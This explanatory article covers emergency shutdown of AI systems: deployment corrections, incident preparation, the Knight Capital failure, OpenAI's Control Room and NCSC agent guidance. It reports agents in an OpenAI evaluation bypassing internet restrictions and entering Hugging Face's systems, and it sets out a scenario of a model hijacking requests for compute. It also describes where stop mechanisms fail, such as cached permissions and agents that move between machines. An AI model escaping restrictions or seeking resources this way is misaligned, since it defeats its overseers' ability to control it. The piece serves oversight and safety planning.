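# Emergency shutdown of AI systems: procedures, automated tools and the choice between speed and orderly transition

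## What is an emergency shutdown of an AI system?

An emergency shutdown stops an AI system, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible to prevent or limit harm. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available.

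Emergency shutdown is older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts have their own versions. In AI policy, the usual name is "kill switch", meaning the technical means of enforcing a stop order, though it is seldom a single button. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch that turns off all the machines, but that for AI the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". One reason is that an AI system in service has several parts, and different organisations control them.

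### The parts of a deployed system, and where a stop can act

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto inference servers, the computers that run the model to produce output. These servers are often in the data centres of a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Customers reach the model through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. Some customers use the model as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending payments, over many steps. An agent needs credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Some businesses also build the model into their own products, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

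| Part | What a stop there does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deleting every copy ends the model for good | The developer, and any partner that holds a copy |
| Inference servers | Cutting power or network halts all output from those machines | The cloud host, or the developer if it runs its own servers |
| Interface | Closing it ends access, for everyone or for chosen callers, while the servers keep running | The developer |
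| An agent's tools and credentials | Revoking a key shuts the agent out of one system | The business running the agent, or the owner of the system that the key opens |
| Products built on the model | Turning off a feature ends the model's use in one product | The business that sells the product |

The state is not in the table because it usually holds none of these controls. It acts by ordering someone who does, as it did with Anthropic. In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) call the party with technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. They also observe that every level allows both narrow and broad stops. A host can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one address or many, with broader stops affecting more bystanders.

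Shutting down one part of an AI system can leave other parts running. If a developer closes its interface, a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's servers is unaffected. The host of those servers is then better placed to act, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) assigns compute providers the job of suspending the hardware that a runaway model would need to spread. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats terminating infrastructure, isolating networks and revoking credentials as alternatives for when the ordinary shutdown fails. All of these measures depend on knowing where the model is running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible.

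### Deployment corrections

Many incidents do not require a full shutdown. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. They focus on models that customers access through a controlled interface, and consider most of these restrictions unenforceable for models whose weights anyone can download.

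They sort the corrections into five families, the last of which is shutdown. The developer can limit users by blocking particular people or groups, or by keeping an allowlist of those who retain access when everyone else loses it. Limits on frequency cap the number of prompts a model accepts, calls it makes to other software, end users it has, or applications customers build on it.

Limits on capability are the most varied type. A developer can reduce how much text the model considers at once, filter its outputs, stop customers from training it further, or prevent an agent from setting itself new sub-goals. It can also try to train a dangerous skill out of the model. To limit use cases, the developer can ban high-stakes applications, provide a narrower version of the model for one task, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.

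A developer can combine these measures according to the threat. Output filters suit dangerous biological designs because a single answer may do the damage. The harm from disinformation grows with volume, so frequency limits are suitable there.

The families differ in speed as well as in breadth. Blocking an account can take effect almost at once. Removing a capability takes longer because developers must retrain the model, then test that the repair holds and has broken nothing else. Even then, O'Brien and colleagues note that a common training method, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying skill. Retraining is therefore better suited to repairing the model after a quicker restriction has contained the harm.

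Narrow corrections also require knowledge that the developer may lack. The June directive restricted access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company withdrew access for everyone, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but the people who use those customers' products are much harder to identify, and few services check nationality at all.

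One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios involves the same weakness. Attackers use a rival company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. The company considers keeping access open for customers on its allowlist but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A full shutdown also cuts off legitimate users, but it doesn't require the company to tell them apart from attackers.

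*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, describes a shorter series of escalating steps: slow down access, suspend one customer, retire a model version with notice, and terminate the whole platform under specified catastrophic conditions. It lists four vendors that partly offer documented procedures of this kind.

### Four forms of shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list four forms of shutdown: market removal, powering off, decommissioning and a moratorium on redeployment. These act on different things, so a developer may need more than one. The paper gives no restoration times, but a developer could probably reverse a shutdown more quickly if it leaves more of the system intact.

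Market removal withdraws the model from customers, and may also withdraw earlier versions that could share the fault. The weights and servers remain intact, so restoring access can be nearly as quick as cutting it off, perhaps a matter of minutes. Deciding that it is safe to restore access takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing first, ideally with outsiders involved, and an "extremely high bar" for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

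Powering off cuts the electricity to the part of the data centre where the model runs. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's own software responding to a command. It is also reversible, but more slowly, because staff have to restart the machines and reload the weights, which probably takes hours for a large installation. Powering off also shuts down anything else running on the same machines.

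In the paper, decommissioning includes deleting or physically destroying the data, systems or assets associated with the model. If every copy of the weights is destroyed, the developer can restore the model only by training it again, which takes months. The word ordinarily has a wider meaning, which is taking a system out of service permanently and deciding what happens to its weights, data, credentials and logs. In that sense, a developer that archives the weights has decommissioned the service but can still restore it. Deletion seldom helps in the first hour of an emergency, because a model without power is already harmless, but it would help if a thief were about to copy the weights.

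A moratorium applies only to a model that has already been stopped. It keeps the model off the market until an independent review approves its return, so it lasts as long as the review takes.

Market removal, the most common of these forms in public discussion, does not affect a model that the developer is still training or testing in-house. In July 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI bypassed restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and entered systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Closing a public interface would not have stopped them. Legislative wording quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026) is broader, defining a "full shutdown" as an end to the training of the model, to the model itself and to all derivatives that the developer controls.

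### Rollback, outage and planned retirement

Three other events can look like an emergency shutdown from the outside. The first is a rollback, which replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Customers keep a service, though usually a somewhat weaker one, so rollback is attractive when the fault is new. It fails when the older version has the same fault, or when nobody yet knows whether it does. According to *The Law of Stop*, Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022 treats rollback and turning features off as separate provisions, and asks teams to state how long each takes to reach every endpoint.

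In an outage, the service stops although nobody decided to stop it. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or degraded from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, citing the company's incident report, says that a new monitoring tool had overloaded the software that manages the company's servers. An outage affects customers in the same way as a shutdown, but the operator wants to restore the service as soon as possible after an outage, while after a shutdown it has to keep the service off until it understands the danger.

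A planned retirement is deliberate but not urgent. The developer tells customers the date in advance and then withdraws the version. If it does this in stages while users move to a replacement, the process is an orderly transition. A developer can also use an orderly transition to respond to a safety problem, if the problem is mild enough to tolerate during the move.

### Time to stop

The speed of a shutdown is its time to stop, which runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour to the last harmful action:

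time to stop = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection time ends when a person or a monitoring program recognises the problem. Decision time ends when a person or program orders the shutdown. Execution time covers the rest, including any delay before the order reaches every machine and any action the system had already started.

Published shutdown times often cover only execution. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's Control Room, a central service, can cut research jobs off from model output within 35 seconds. This is measured from when the instruction arrives, so it excludes the time a monitor needs to notice something and the time anyone takes to act on it, a distinction CIOL also draws. The job's own code may keep running afterwards, but it can't get any more output from the model.

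Another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios illustrates how large the first two terms can be. At 1 a.m. a model starts hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. About 15% of requests get unrelated answers in the first hour, rising to about 30% over the next, but only a tenth of those answers reach a person who could mark them as bad. An automatic limit closes the interface to most customers when 3% of responses are marked as bad. If the limit counts all responses, the share marked as bad can be no more than 1.5% in the first hour and reaches 3% only towards 3 a.m., even if every affected user complains. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. and then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. Detection and decision have taken roughly four hours, and customers on the allowlist have been receiving corrupted answers throughout.

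Four hours may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives odd replies, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* therefore sets a relative standard, under which detection and intervention must take less time than the AI system needs for any action that matters to safety.

The obvious way to meet such a standard is to shut the system down early, on little evidence. But an emergency shutdown has two conflicting aims, to stop the harm quickly and to avoid breaking services that people rely on. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to be more likely than any targeted restriction to break customers' applications and, in some industries, to cause deaths.

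The best-known early withdrawals of AI systems happened before anyone had time to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, in 2022 after three days because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once other products rely on it. By December 2024, according to PYMNTS, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and 1.3 million developers in the United States had built on OpenAI's products.

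## What has to be ready before an emergency?

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an AI incident into four stages, adapted from cybersecurity. Preparation means deciding what could go wrong, when to act and who may act. Monitoring means watching the model in use and sorting real incidents from false alarms. In execution, staff contain the harm by restricting the model or shutting it down, move customers to a fallback and start fixing the cause. Recovery means testing the fix, deciding whether to restore the model and finding out why nobody foresaw the failure.

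Preparation mainly reduces the time it takes to decide. A fast shutdown switch is of little use if an alert arrives at night and the person on duty doesn't know what the switch turns off or whether they are allowed to use it.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software was not AI, but like many AI agents it acted at high speed, with the company's money, and without anyone approving each step.

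The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software, which left Power Peg without a working way to stop, and did not retest it. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on its eight order servers. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check.

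At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived, so the firm did not act on the warning.

When trading opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software placing the orders. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

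Knight had no procedure for halting the order software, and its technology team had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The team therefore looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they rolled back the seven servers that had the new code. This spread the fault, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and now responded to the setting there too.

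The orders stopped after about 45 minutes, by which time Knight had traded more than 397 million shares. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Disconnecting the server at 9:35 would have interrupted service to customers, but probably at a small fraction of that cost. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the order software had no equivalent safeguard.

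### What is running, and what depends on it

Preparation starts with a list of every model and agent in service, with the machines each one runs on, the credentials it holds and the person responsible for it. A developer's list has to include any copies held by partners and cloud hosts. If the list is incomplete, staff can miss a copy during a shutdown, much as Knight's technician missed a server.

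*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists ways a stop can fail, several of which result from poor records. The order may go to the wrong copy of an agent, or the agent may have moved to another machine. A stored login may keep working after someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, then checked and condensed them, so these are possibilities to test for, not a record of past incidents.

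In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) and have procedures to decommission and phase them out safely, without adding to the risk (GOVERN 1.7). The procedures depend on the inventory, because an organisation can hardly write one for a system it does not know it has.

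The next thing to prepare is a map of dependencies, which should show what would stop working if each system were shut down and which customers or staff would notice first. The Australian government's *Statement 40* calls for a similar impact analysis before an agency retires an AI system, to identify dependencies and any alternatives needed to keep services running. The guidance concerns planned retirements, but the same map would be useful in an emergency, when there is no time to draw one. Without it, staff discover dependencies only when a shutdown breaks them, or they delay the shutdown because they fear what might break.

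The map should also show what the organisation needs to carry out a stop. Suppose a company lets an agent manage the login system that its engineers use to reach the servers. An engineer who stops the agent may then be unable to log in and check that it has stopped.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets three rules for dependencies like this. First, no technical or operational dependency may prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown while the system is running. Second, if such a dependency appears anyway, the organisation must detect it and restore its ability to stop the system before the system takes any further action that matters to safety. Third, if the dependency has already led to losses, the organisation must stop or isolate the system another way, then redesign it before putting it back into service.

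The rule about detection is the most demanding, because it makes losing a working shutdown mechanism a reason to suspend a system even when the system is behaving well. Most businesses would find that hard to accept. A business can also come to depend on a system without anyone changing the software. For example, a company that lays off the staff who used to do an agent's work may find a year later that it can no longer turn the agent off without seriously disrupting its operations.

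### Triggers and the authority to stop

A written trigger links a threat to a threshold and an action. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The action is an emergency meeting, after which safety-critical customers on an allowlist keep their access and everyone else goes back to an older model until the developer fixes the problem.

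Without a trigger, staff have to decide how much evidence is enough while the harm continues. They may also wait for a diagnosis, as Knight's staff did. A good trigger is therefore based on effects that staff can see without knowing the cause, such as an account far above its limit.

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, takes a similar line. MANAGE 2.4 asks organisations to have ways to bypass, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and to assign responsibility for using them. There are five occasions for doing so:

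- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate;
- an adequate fix is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible fixes would not satisfy laws, norms or standards;
- monitoring has detected an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

The last of these describes Knight's position at 9:35 fairly well. NIST also wants organisations to set decision thresholds, plan backup systems, preserve evidence, investigate the root cause and write down the criteria for returning a system to service. But it sets no thresholds or time limits itself. The playbook is voluntary and, in NIST's words, "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". NIST is revising the framework behind it.

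No list of triggers will cover everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training staff for unfamiliar problems and giving them general severity levels, temporary restrictions to apply while they investigate, and a known person to call. Staff also need alerts they will recognize and act on. Knight's emails went to people who did not know they were warnings, and staff learn to ignore a monitoring system that raises too many false alarms.

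Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown, and a deputy must have it whenever that person is unavailable. In O'Brien and colleagues' hijacking scenario, the security team lead could order the 5 a.m. shutdown alone because the company's written plan allowed it. Requiring the chief executive's approval would have delayed the shutdown further.

The catalogue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests that when nobody clearly has this authority, each person assumes someone else is dealing with the problem, or approval takes so long that the stop comes too late. People may also know they should act but hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves. A written promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith would help with this.

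Some organisations let many of their staff order a stop. Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker pause the production line, and Amazon lets customer-service staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues offer these as models to consider but do not recommend any particular division of authority for AI developers. Giving more people the power to stop a system will cause more needless stops, which can make staff less willing to order or obey later ones. Wide authority therefore seems best suited to stops that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as pausing refunds. For a model that hospitals rely on, a short rota of trained people is probably safer.

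### Contacts and contracts

The person who orders a stop may need help within minutes from a cloud host, or from a payment provider, which may be able to block an agent's payments faster than the agent's owner can. The contact list should include night-time phone numbers for these companies, and staff should keep a copy of it somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems they may be shutting down.

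The list should also include customers, ranked by urgency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer first contact safety-critical users, such as the makers of mental health or cybersecurity apps, and explain what they can switch to. For individual subscribers, a public announcement and an email may be enough. A developer that has not ranked its customers in advance will probably tell everyone at once, and those who most need help will have to wait for it alongside everyone else. Any regulator with a reporting deadline should be on the list too, since the deadline can be as short as 24 hours under California's SB 53.

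Contracts can make it expensive to shut down a model. Many service agreements promise a minimum percentage of uptime or a maximum time to resolve a fault. A developer that shuts down a dangerous model breaks these promises, and the pressure to switch it back on grows every hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies and refund terms whose cost the developer has worked out before release, so that the expense does not deter it from acting. They also recommend that contracts require fallback plans, mainly for uses where an interruption could hurt people.

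An exception of this kind shifts the losses from a stop onto customers, who have good reason to resist vague wording. A clause that allowed interruption "for safety reasons", without defining them, could also let a developer interrupt service because it was short of servers. Customers could reasonably ask for a list of qualifying emergencies and a requirement that the developer notify them.

### Drills

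An unrehearsed plan may contain phone numbers of people who have left and commands that no longer work. O'Brien and colleagues want operators to practise for both the most likely and the most serious events, and to update the plan whenever staff, technology or threats change.

Knight reviewed its controls only on paper. The SEC found that the firm's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Staff also had to spend considerable time filling gaps in the written description of the controls before they could evaluate them. A drill avoids these problems if it starts with a fault and the people on duty have to stop it with whatever they have.

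Drills are also risky. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by changing the system involved and adding a line to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did. A drill should end only when someone has confirmed that the system is back on live data with its normal settings, and the review afterwards should look for the same weakness in other systems.

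Organisations can limit the danger of drills by first talking through a scenario, then stopping a test copy of the system, and then stopping the real one at a quiet hour. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off its own servers at random so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. For an AI system, the most useful result of a drill is a measurement of how long it takes to stop the system, with detection, decision and execution timed separately. At least one drill should take place at night with the deputy in charge, because a shutdown is easier during the day with the whole team present.

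### How ready are the AI companies?

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that these frameworks did not share a consistent approach to escalating risks. The frameworks also lacked clear thresholds for when to begin an emergency response to a loss of control, meaning a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system. Somani and colleagues recommend well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises.

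Companies have revised their frameworks since then, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws on newer material, including the version Anthropic published in February 2026. The researchers combined public documents from several developers to describe one generic company that uses AI agents on its own code. They found the documents fairly detailed on access controls and monitoring. The documents also describe some ability to pause, restrict or reroute a model if confidence in it drops, but they don't specify who may do so. They do name an executive who can approve a model for temporary internal use before a full audit is complete.

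This imbalance is worrying because a company that has to work out during an emergency who can order a shutdown will tend to lose time. But the finding concerns what companies publish, and the researchers accept that companies may have assigned the authority internally. It also concerns in-house use, so teams that handle incidents in public products may have clearer orders. The record on speed is no more reassuring. Where it gives a figure, a person looks at a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it has ended, although automatic controls may block some actions sooner.

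Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies are ready, and more detailed frameworks alone wouldn't change that. The researchers propose that developers publish aggregate figures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and share the full data confidentially with an auditor. A company could also publish the job title of the person authorized to order a stop and the date of its last drill without revealing much that would help an attacker.

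### An example procedure

A smaller business can fit its procedure on one page. Suppose a retailer has a customer-service agent that can refund up to $200 without approval and normally issues about 60 refunds an hour. The roles, thresholds and times here are invented, and a real business would need to set its own.

The retailer gives the agent its own payment key, so revoking it does not stop sales. The duty supervisor on each shift may stop the agent without asking anyone, and the on-call engineer is the deputy. Both have a printed sheet with the phone numbers of the payment provider and the company that supplies the model. The triggers for a shutdown are more than 30 refunds in ten minutes, any refund to a card that was not used for the purchase, or a report from staff of refunds they cannot explain.

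| Time after the alert | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Monitoring software | Phones the duty supervisor and the on-call engineer |
| By 5 minutes | Duty supervisor | Checks the ten latest refunds and orders a stop unless every one has an innocent explanation; if the supervisor has not answered after 3 minutes, the engineer decides |
| By 10 minutes | On-call engineer | Revokes the payment key, cancels queued refunds and closes the agent's open chats |
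| By 15 minutes | On-call engineer | Checks the payment provider's records for new refunds and, if there are any, phones the provider to block them |
| By 20 minutes | Duty supervisor | Sends waiting customers to human staff and posts a notice on the chat page |
| By 60 minutes | On-call engineer | Copies the logs, prompts and settings before anyone changes or restarts the agent |
| By 60 minutes | Duty supervisor | Informs the head of customer service, the finance team and the company's lawyers |
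| Before any restart | Head of customer service and a second engineer | Confirm the cause, test the repair on dummy orders and sign the decision to restart |

The cost of those first ten minutes depends on how fast the agent can pay out. If a fault made it issue 30 refunds a minute at $200 each, it would have paid out $6,200 by the time the alert came, after about a minute. It could then pay out another $60,000 before the engineer revoked the key. A cap of five refunds a minute would reduce that $60,000 to $10,000. Customers would seldom notice the cap, because the agent issues one refund a minute on a normal day.

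## How is a running AI system stopped?

The retailer's engineer can stop the agent by revoking one key. A large AI developer may have thousands of jobs running on shared servers, many of them using code that researchers wrote for a single experiment. OpenAI built Control Room to stop such jobs and announced it on 9 November 2026, after incidents such as the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Control Room

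Control Room connects three pieces of software. The workload is the job a researcher wants done, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine is a model running on its processors, ready to answer requests. The Control Room service records every job and determines whether it may continue.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Shutting down an engine would therefore interrupt other people's work, and the job that caused the problem might carry on elsewhere. Control Room acts on the job itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence, following OpenAI's blog post:

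1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns a unique identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before answering, the engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model generates a response and the engine sends it back.
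5. If a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job can still send requests, but Control Room now denies permission and the engine refuses them.

A single order covers every model and engine that the job uses. OpenAI requires a safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. The safety case should also help whoever receives an alert, since they can look up what the job was supposed to do.

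OpenAI put the check in the engine because each research team writes and runs its own code and changes it often. A stop command in that code would have to work in every version, and a bug might keep a job from stopping. Requests to the models pass through much less code, and that code is more uniform, so one check can cover every job. Knight Capital did the opposite and put Power Peg's counter inside the order software.

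The check works only on engines that include it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI uses agents and ordinary programs to search continuously for jobs running outside the system.

### The 35-second delay

OpenAI attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache, a store of recent answers. The engines handle so many requests that checking each one with the central service would put a heavy load on it. An engine presumably keeps each permission for a short time and reuses it. If it stored a permission just before the stop order, it would keep serving the job until that permission expired.

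Suppose a job consists of 1,000 agents that each act every 5 seconds. In the worst case, they can still take 7,000 actions after the order:

1,000 agents × (35 seconds ÷ 5 seconds) = 7,000 actions

If the stored permissions expire at evenly spread times, the average would be about half that. Many of the actions would probably be harmless, such as reading a file. But the total could be much higher if a model's last answer was a program that sends hundreds of emails, because the job's code can run that program without further output from the model. Each minute spent deciding whether to stop the job adds another 12,000 actions.

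OpenAI has described the start of the 35 seconds in two ways. In its announcement on X, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), the time runs from "a decision to intervene". In its blog post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, it runs from when Control Room "receives an instruction to stop a job". These are practically the same if a monitoring program both makes the decision and sends the instruction. A person who decides to stop a job then has to find its identifier and send the instruction, which could easily take longer than 35 seconds.

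The figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and no data on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job. The figure applies only to research systems. OpenAI runs its public products on separate infrastructure, which Raj describes as more centralised and already equipped with ways to take a model down.

### When the control itself breaks

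Control Room is fail-closed. If a fault or an attack disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at launch and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

The drawback is that one broken service can halt every job that depends on it, including jobs nobody was worried about. Training runs may lose any progress since their last save. An attacker could also disrupt OpenAI's research by disabling that one service. A fail-open design would avoid these problems, but a dangerous job could then keep running during an outage with no central way to stop it.

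For research, fail-closed is probably the right choice, because an interruption mostly wastes time and money. It is harder to justify for a model that hospital staff are using, because a sudden refusal could hurt someone. The operator would need a fallback that starts as soon as the model stops answering.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which could make failures of Control Room more disruptive. Stored permissions may currently keep jobs running through an outage of a few seconds, but an engine that has to check for permission every time would stop at once. The central service would then have to be even more reliable.

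### Other ways to stop a system

Few organisations have anything like Control Room, but many can use at least some of the measures below, which are listed roughly from narrowest to broadest. None should depend on the model's cooperation.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One agent's current task | The agent's other sessions, and any programs it has started |
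| Revoking credentials | Access to the accounts that those credentials open | The agent itself, and its access to anything that needs no login |
| Cutting network access | Contact between the agent and outside systems | Programs on the agent's own machine, including the model if it runs there |
| Redirecting traffic to an older version | New answers from the faulty version | The service, and the agents that customers have built on it |
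| Closing the service | Customers' access to the model | The developer's in-house use, and customers' own software |
| Powering off servers | All computing on those machines | Copies of the model on other machines |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, recommends combining several of these. Its interim advice on AI agents came out on 20 August 2026 and will eventually be replaced by formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice's central demand is for organisations to have a way to "pull the plug" on their agents at once when something goes wrong. The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so it also wants controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network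 access and cut its link to the model.

### Stopping one agent

An agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a prompt, the model replies with an action, and the software carries out the action and reports the result in the next prompt. Ending or pausing the session breaks the loop, but a pause is easier to reverse. OpenAI describes a monitor for long sessions that checks the whole series of actions, not just the latest one. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. Because a mistaken pause does little harm, pausing is a good response to weak evidence.

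Ending a session may not stop everything the agent started. If it has launched a long-running program or another agent, staff have to find and stop that separately, so the agent's software should record everything it launches.

Revoking credentials limits what all of these can do. The NCSC's advice covers four kinds of credential: API keys, OAuth grants (by which a user lets one service act in another), SSH keys (which give access to remote servers) and logged-in sessions. Staff may have to cancel each in a different place. Changing an account's password, for example, does not always end an open session.

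Many companies would struggle to list the credentials their agents hold. The IT services firm Acora points out in *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent* that companies often deploy agents without the checks they apply when an employee joins, changes roles or leaves. Someone usually closes an employee's accounts when they leave, but companies may have no such routine for agents.

*Kill switches for autonomous AI agents* warns that many agents may share the same credentials, so that revoking them stops the healthy agents along with the faulty one. The staff on duty may then hesitate to revoke them. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire as soon as is practical. Access through a ten-minute credential ends within ten minutes even if nobody revokes it, unless something renews it automatically.

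The NCSC also suggests keeping credentials in a proxy, an intermediary program that adds them to the agent's requests. The agent never holds them, so staff can block its access at the proxy without searching for copies.

Staff can cut an agent's network access even if they don't know which credentials it holds. This is easiest if the agent already runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default and allowing only those the task requires, which leaves few connections to close in an emergency. Staff should keep the connection that carries the agent's logs so they can see whether the stop has worked.

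The effect of cutting an agent's network connection also depends on where the model runs. Many agents use a model on another company's servers, and losing the connection leaves the agent's software without new instructions, much as Control Room does. If the model is on the same machine as the agent, the agent can keep running with whatever is stored there.

Under the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, an agent has no external access and runs on a locally hosted model. Such an agent can do little harm outside its own machine, but staff cannot stop it by cutting an outside connection to the model. They would have to end the process or switch off the machine. The NCSC has a similar scale for separating agents from other work, and its top level is dedicated hardware. An organisation that uses the top level of both scales can power off the agent's machine without stopping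 anything else.

A developer can also stop every job that has a particular ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined the workloads one by one. The company says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay, but a pause on all research would presumably have cost more. A developer can be this selective only if it knows which tools each job can use. Otherwise it must stop every job or risk missing a dangerous one.

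### Stopping a whole model

If the fault is in the model, stopping one agent at a time is too slow. A large service can route requests through a gateway, a program that decides which model answers each one. *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents* describes using a gateway to send traffic away from a faulty model, or to block only certain kinds of request. Staff can redirect traffic quickly if an older version of the model is already running and has enough capacity.

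Redirecting traffic works less well for tasks already in progress. The replacement model receives the conversation so far, including anything the faulty model wrote, so an agent halfway through a job may continue with a bad plan. A chatbot user might notice the problem and start again. For agents, it is probably safer to cancel the unfinished tasks and restart them from the original instructions.

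Closing the service stops the model from answering customers, but it does not stop the software they have built around it. A customer's agent still has its credentials and may have actions waiting. Some software also switches automatically to another company's model when the first one stops responding. This is useful in an ordinary outage, but if someone has tampered with the agent's instructions, the second model may carry out the altered instructions. The developer can warn its customers, but only they can turn off their own agents.

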